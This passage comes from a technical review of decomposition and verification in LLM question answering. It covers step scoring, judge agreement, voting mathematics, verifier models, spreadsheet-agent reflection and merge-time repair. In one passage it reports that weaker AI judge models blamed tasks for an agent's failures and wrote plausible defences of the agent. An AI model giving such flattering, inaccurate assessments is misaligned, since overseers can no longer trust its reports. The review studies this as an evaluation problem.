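Another problem with scoring steps against a gold plan is that a question can have several valid plans. To answer the running example, a model could list the capitals of all present EU members from north to south and go down the list until it reaches a founding member's capital. It would pass Helsinki, Tallinn, Stockholm, Riga, Copenhagen, Vilnius and Dublin before reaching Berlin and correctly answering "Germany". Few of these steps match the gold plan, which starts with the founders. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't recognise all valid alternatives.

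Their scoring does allow for different wording. A separate model turns each sub-question into a vector, and the program counts a gold step as found if one of the model's own sub-questions is similar enough. The result depends heavily on the similarity required and on the model that measures it. The table shows the average share of gold steps found in the same plans from setting C:

| Model measuring similarity | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 |
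|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 91.3% | 83.6% | 71.4% | 50.4% |
| BGE-large-v1.5 | 78.7% | 62.1% | 47.4% | 23.0% |
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 70.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% | 17.6% |

Liu and colleagues used e5-large-v2 with a threshold of 0.85. At that threshold, all three similarity models ranked the nine tested models in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The scores can therefore show which models plan more like the gold standard, but a score such as "83.6% of steps found" means little by itself.

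People who label steps by hand don't always agree either. Rahman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two annotators reached 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step went wrong first. This is good agreement, but in some runs the "right" step is still a matter of judgement.

Language models used as judges agree less on fine distinctions. When two models classified mistakes that people had already located, agreement was κ = 0.64 on whether a mistake was new or followed from an earlier one, but 0.30 on its exact type. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that judge models can disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

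Letting a judge run code can make it more reliable. *Verifying the Verifiers* compared three models at different levels of access: reading only the text of a run, inspecting its files, or also executing code and tests. The best combination, GPT-5.2 Codex with full access, agreed with human labels at a κ of 0.833, but the benefit of running code depended on the model. Weaker judges tended to blame the task for the agent's failures and wrote plausible defences of what the agent had done.

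In the running example, a judge could defend "the Netherlands" by pointing to the reading that uses Bonn. That would not explain the failure if the system never adopted this reading and simply retrieved an outdated capital. To tell these cases apart, the judge needs to see the sub-question as written, the passage used to answer it, and the final answer.

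## Checks, repeated sampling and repair

Every remedy for a faulty decomposition stops some errors but misses others. The table lists the four main remedies, each with an error from the running example that it could miss.

| Remedy | Errors it can stop | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks references and types | Unknown names, cycles, wrong types | Berlin and Amsterdam swap latitudes |
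| A second model call judges each sub-answer | Sub-answers that the evidence contradicts or does not support | The search finds only an old passage on Bonn, so "Bonn" looks well supported |
| The program samples each step several times and takes a vote | Random slips | Step 2 asks about "West Germany", so every sample returns Bonn |
| The last call may correct what it receives | Visible gaps and contradictions | The list of capitals looks complete but includes Bonn |

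Some measures described earlier address narrower problems. Restating known values helps a model keep track of them, hard filters keep rejected passages out of the last call, and abstaining on disagreement withholds some wrong answers.

### Plans that pass a structural check

In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models planned disaster-response work with 26 software tools. A model wrote a set of candidate plans, usually 32 or 34, for each of 183 tasks. A program then removed plans with structural faults, and a vote chose among the rest. In eleven sets of candidates, the structural check never removed the last correct plan for a task.

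The check still let through plans that sent the wrong input to a step. For example, a plan could pass if it sent a map of detected objects to a step that needed a generated image. In 73 cases, the vote selected a wrong plan that used the right tools in the right order, and 68 of those plans sent the wrong output from one step to another.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a model gets a step right 90% of the time. The program runs the step three times and keeps the answer that at least two runs return. If the runs err independently, the right answer wins with probability

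0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

If a plan needs ten such steps, the chance that all ten are right rises from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 75% (0.972¹⁰), but the plan takes three times as many calls.

The gain vanishes if all three runs make the same errors. In the table's middle row, the model gets the same 5% of steps wrong in every run, and its other errors are random. A single run is right 90% of the time in every row.

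| How errors fall | One step, three samples | Ten steps, three samples | Ten steps, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 97.2% | 75% | 100% |
| Half shared | 94.2% | 55% | 60% |
| All shared | 90.0% | 35% | 35% |

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general formula. If the votes have correlation γ, then n votes are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of votes is worth more than five independent ones. But correlation by itself doesn't stop a large vote from reaching the right answer. Voting fails permanently only on those questions where a shared cause makes most of the votes wrong.

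Repeated runs of one model can give almost identical answers. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast votes on behalf of individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of the voters. Five runs were no better than one for the group of voters that the model represented worst.

Different models can share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because the vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

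Voting lowers accuracy when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a vote over three runs is right only 35% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems tested, although their average accuracy rose. This can happen if accuracy falls slightly on many problems that the model rarely solves and rises a lot on a few that it usually solves.

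Shared errors also limited voting in the disaster-response study. On 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks, depending on the set of candidates, a correct plan was available but lost to a wrong one. The researchers examined 60 of these losses and found real mistakes in 57 of the winning plans. The other three only listed independent steps in a different order. One wrong plan, which made a step wait for another unnecessarily, received 25 of 32 votes. In two runs of the same procedure with Qwen3.5-9B, wrong plans won both votes on 25 tasks, and on 24 of those the same wrong plan won each time.

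### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 mini solve the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, using a separate call for every vote on every move.

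Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next step.

If a single call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

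pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. Suppose each call is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. It is about 35% with a lead of two votes, and 99.9% with a lead of three. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

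The program also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then asked again. It did not try to repair malformed replies, because in earlier tests these often came with confused reasoning. Roughly 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model tried to move a disk that lay underneath another, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

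Discarding long replies hardly changed average accuracy because they were rare. The main benefit was fewer shared errors. When the researchers instead allowed long replies and repaired their format, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independent errors would produce.

One step still needed 18 votes. In the sample replies for that step, the wrong answers came from reading a stack of disks from the wrong end and moving disk 13 instead of disk 2. These wrong answers gave different resulting positions, so the program counted them as different answers. This split the votes for wrong answers, which probably helped the correct answer win.

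The puzzle is a favourable case because every prompt included the strategy, so the model didn't have to work out a plan. Each step also had one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program could compare votes exactly. The steps were much alike, and the researchers could measure the error rate on sample steps before choosing the required lead. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a known procedure reliably.

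Most question answering lacks these advantages. Two correct answers to the same sub-question may use different words, and some sub-questions are much harder than others. If the plan contains the wrong sub-questions, voting on each sub-answer only makes the model answer them more consistently.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had the model itself decide, by voting, how to split multiplication problems, solve the parts and combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem tested and reached the 95% target on six-digit ones. This shows that voting can extend to planning, at least for a task with exact answers.

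### A second call that judges each sub-answer

In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had one model answer questions step by step while another, the verifier, checked each step against the supplied passages. When the verifier found an error, it explained the problem and suggested a correction. The researchers tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 questions that each require combining several facts.

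| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No checking | 76.7% |
| The model checks its own steps | 75.2% |
| A separately trained verifier checks them | 85.6% |

Four of the five models became less accurate when they checked their own steps, but Llama 3.1 8B improved from 66.6% to 74.3%. The separate verifier improved all five. On a smaller set of 300 questions, it also raised two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, though these gains are only nine and ten more correct answers.

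Some of the improvement may come from the verifier helping to solve the question. Gemma 3 12B reached 81.9% accuracy when the verifier only explained errors and 85.5% when it only suggested corrections. All five models also ended up between 84% and 86%, after starting between 67% and 81%. The researchers trained the verifier on questions from the same datasets and excluded test questions whose supporting facts they could not trace automatically, so a verifier would probably help less with unfamiliar questions or incomplete sources.

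Kwon and colleagues also saw cases where the verifier gave correct advice but the answering model didn't follow it. A system therefore needs to check the revised step too, and to limit the number of attempts.

A language model used as a judge may miss many errors even if it rarely raises false alarms. In Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, GPT-4.1 mini checked recorded runs by three kinds of search agent. When it reported an error, it was right 80% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the agent and dataset, but it found only 32% to 62% of the runs that contained errors.

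Jeon and colleagues built an alternative called GraphRail. A model turns the question, the retrieved documents and the reasoning into short statements of fact, and a program compares them. In the running example, it could flag a conflict if a retrieved passage gives Berlin as Germany's capital but the reasoning uses Bonn. GraphRail detected errors in 85% to 98.5% of the runs that contained them.

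The version of GraphRail with a 4-billion-parameter model found most faulty runs partly by flagging almost everything. For one agent on HotpotQA, where 45.2% of runs had no error, it found 96% of the faulty runs, but only 58.1% of the runs it flagged were faulty. These figures imply that it also flagged more than four in five error-free runs, compared with about one in seven for GPT-4.1 mini. Such a check could help decide which runs to examine more closely, but it would be a poor reason to reject an answer automatically.

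The effect of GraphRail's feedback during a run depended on the agent. On one dataset, the feedback raised the accuracy of Search-R1, a model trained to search, from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. On HotpotQA, it lowered the accuracy of a ReAct agent from 42.0% to between 39.0% and 40.4%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that ReAct's format mixed the feedback with the retrieved evidence, which made it harder to use.

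A judge can also undo good decisions. In the disaster-response study, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a model review the three plans with the most votes, using the tools' specifications. It corrected 90 wrong choices but replaced 175 correct ones with wrong plans. When the vote was wrong but at least one of the three plans was correct, the model chose a correct plan about half the time, compared with 36% for random choice. But the vote was right much more often than wrong, so even a modest rate of wrong changes outweighed the gains. Allowing changes only after close votes avoided most of the harm but brought no reliable improvement.

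Correctly identifying an error helps only if the system then makes the right repair. Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *LM²*, trained a verifier to sort faulty sub-answers by type. If the answering model misunderstood the sub-question, used a wrong concept or procedure, or went wrong in the first step, the system wrote a new sub-question. It did not do so for a calculation mistake, so the mistake could remain even after the verifier had found it. In the running example, a new sub-question would help if the old one asked about "West Germany", because repeating the old one would probably return Bonn again.

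### What the checker should be asked

*SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that edits spreadsheets. A manager model splits the user's request into subtasks, an action model carries them out, and a reflection model compares the spreadsheet before and after each action. If the reflection model finds a mistake, the action model tries again. A program also rejects malformed commands before they run. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini on 221 tasks.

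| Version | Correct | Plausible but wrong file | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model alone | 55.2% | 33.0% | 11.8% |
| With reflection | 59.7% | 35.3% | 5.0% |
| With manager | 56.6% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| With both | 58.4% | 23.5% | 18.1% |

Reflection added 4.5 points to accuracy. The manager added another 1.4, which was not statistically significant, but it reduced silent errors, in which the system returns a plausible but wrong file, from 35% of tasks with reflection alone to 24%. Most of these avoided errors became visible failures rather than correct files. That is still useful when a wrong number in a finished spreadsheet would do more harm than an unfinished spreadsheet.

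An earlier version of the reflection model did considerable harm. It was prompted to judge whether the spreadsheet now satisfied the whole subtask, so it rejected correct intermediate steps because later steps were still missing. Of its 571 verdicts, 76% were rejections, and 95% of those followed an action that had run without an error. The action model then repeated its previous action 32% of the time, compared with 12% without any reflection model, and 39% of subtasks never finished, compared with 18%.

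The question in the final version is only whether the last action achieved its own stated purpose. Only 4% of the verdicts were negative, and the action model repeated itself 2% of the time. The wording of the question may not be the only reason for these low rates, because this version also keeps rejected actions in the history and accepts an action after two rejections.

A model can make a similar mistake when it checks passages against the original question instead of the sub-question. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) tested how well a verifier separated useful passages from irrelevant ones for questions that combine several facts. On passages for a later step, the verifier scored 0.546 (chance is 0.5) when it compared them with the original question and 0.840 when it compared them with the sub-question. This supports the earlier advice to judge a passage against its own sub-question.

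The same applies to sub-answers. In the running example, the check after step 2 should test whether the list gives the present capital of each founding member. The last check must still use the original question, because otherwise it could accept "Berlin" where the user asked for a country.

### Letting the last call correct what it receives

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model splits problems, solves the parts and merges the answers. It also tests whether the merging call can repair earlier errors. Llama 3 70B splits a problem into smaller ones, splits those again if necessary, and merges their answers level by level. One task was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters. The table shows results when the prompt contained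 only examples of other kinds of problem.

| Words in the list | Splitting correct | Solving correct | Merging correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

The model always split the list correctly and was fairly accurate at the other two stages. But a list of 90 words took about 26 calls, and an error in one part often carried into the merged answer. With examples of the same task in the prompt, the final answer for a 90-word list was right 45% of the time.

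The researchers told the merging model that it could fix mistakes in the sub-answers. In a second task, the model had to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the order. It sometimes referred to an earlier answer in the wrong format, so the program did not recognise the reference and the next call received only "Reverse the following list:", with no list. Allowing the merging model to make corrections helped in these cases.

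The merging call could detect the missing list because its prompt included the original problem and the text of each sub-problem, as well as the sub-answers. It ignored the faulty sub-answers and solved the original problem directly. A merging call that received only the sub-answers would have been much less likely to detect that the list was missing.

This kind of repair works only if the model can solve the problem in one call, so it is least useful for problems that are too long or too hard to answer directly. The merging call may also miss a flaw in a sub-problem that looks complete, such as "What was the capital of West Germany?", and use its answer, or it may replace a correct sub-answer with a wrong one from memory. When the merging call does not use the chain, its answer no longer depends on the steps that a person would check.

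### Splitting only after a direct attempt fails

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues found that splitting helped only once problems reached a certain size. With general examples in the prompt, a vote over several direct attempts did better on short lists, but splitting overtook it somewhere between 10 and 20 words on the letter task and between 5 and 7 words on the reversal task.

They also prove that when no later call corrects errors, splitting can beat a single direct attempt only if the model is more likely to both split and merge correctly than to solve the whole problem directly, and every sub-problem is easier than the whole. For example, a model that always splits correctly but merges correctly only 81% of the time can't beat a direct method that is right 85% of the time. If the merging call repairs errors, splitting can still beat the direct method.

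The spreadsheet study gives weak evidence for the same rule. Adding the manager raised accuracy by 6.2 points on tasks with formulas, which often need a sequence of actions. It lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on pivot tables, which the action model could create with a single command. The drop was three tasks out of 39, so it may be due to chance. Chen, Cheng and colleagues connect the pattern to ADaPT, an earlier method that splits a task only when the model can't carry it out directly.

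To follow this rule, a system has to detect when a direct attempt has failed. That is easy if a command crashes or a test fails, but a wrong answer to a factual question usually looks like a right one. The system then needs a warning sign, such as low confidence or disagreement between attempts.

For illustration, suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly when asked directly, and that splitting corrects 40% of its wrong answers but spoils 15% of its right ones. If the system splits every question, it gains 80 correct answers and loses 120, for a total of 760. If it first runs a check that flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and splits only the 220 flagged questions, it gains 56 and loses 12, for a total of 844. A weaker check that flags 30% of the wrong answers and the same 10% of the right ones would bring the total to 812.
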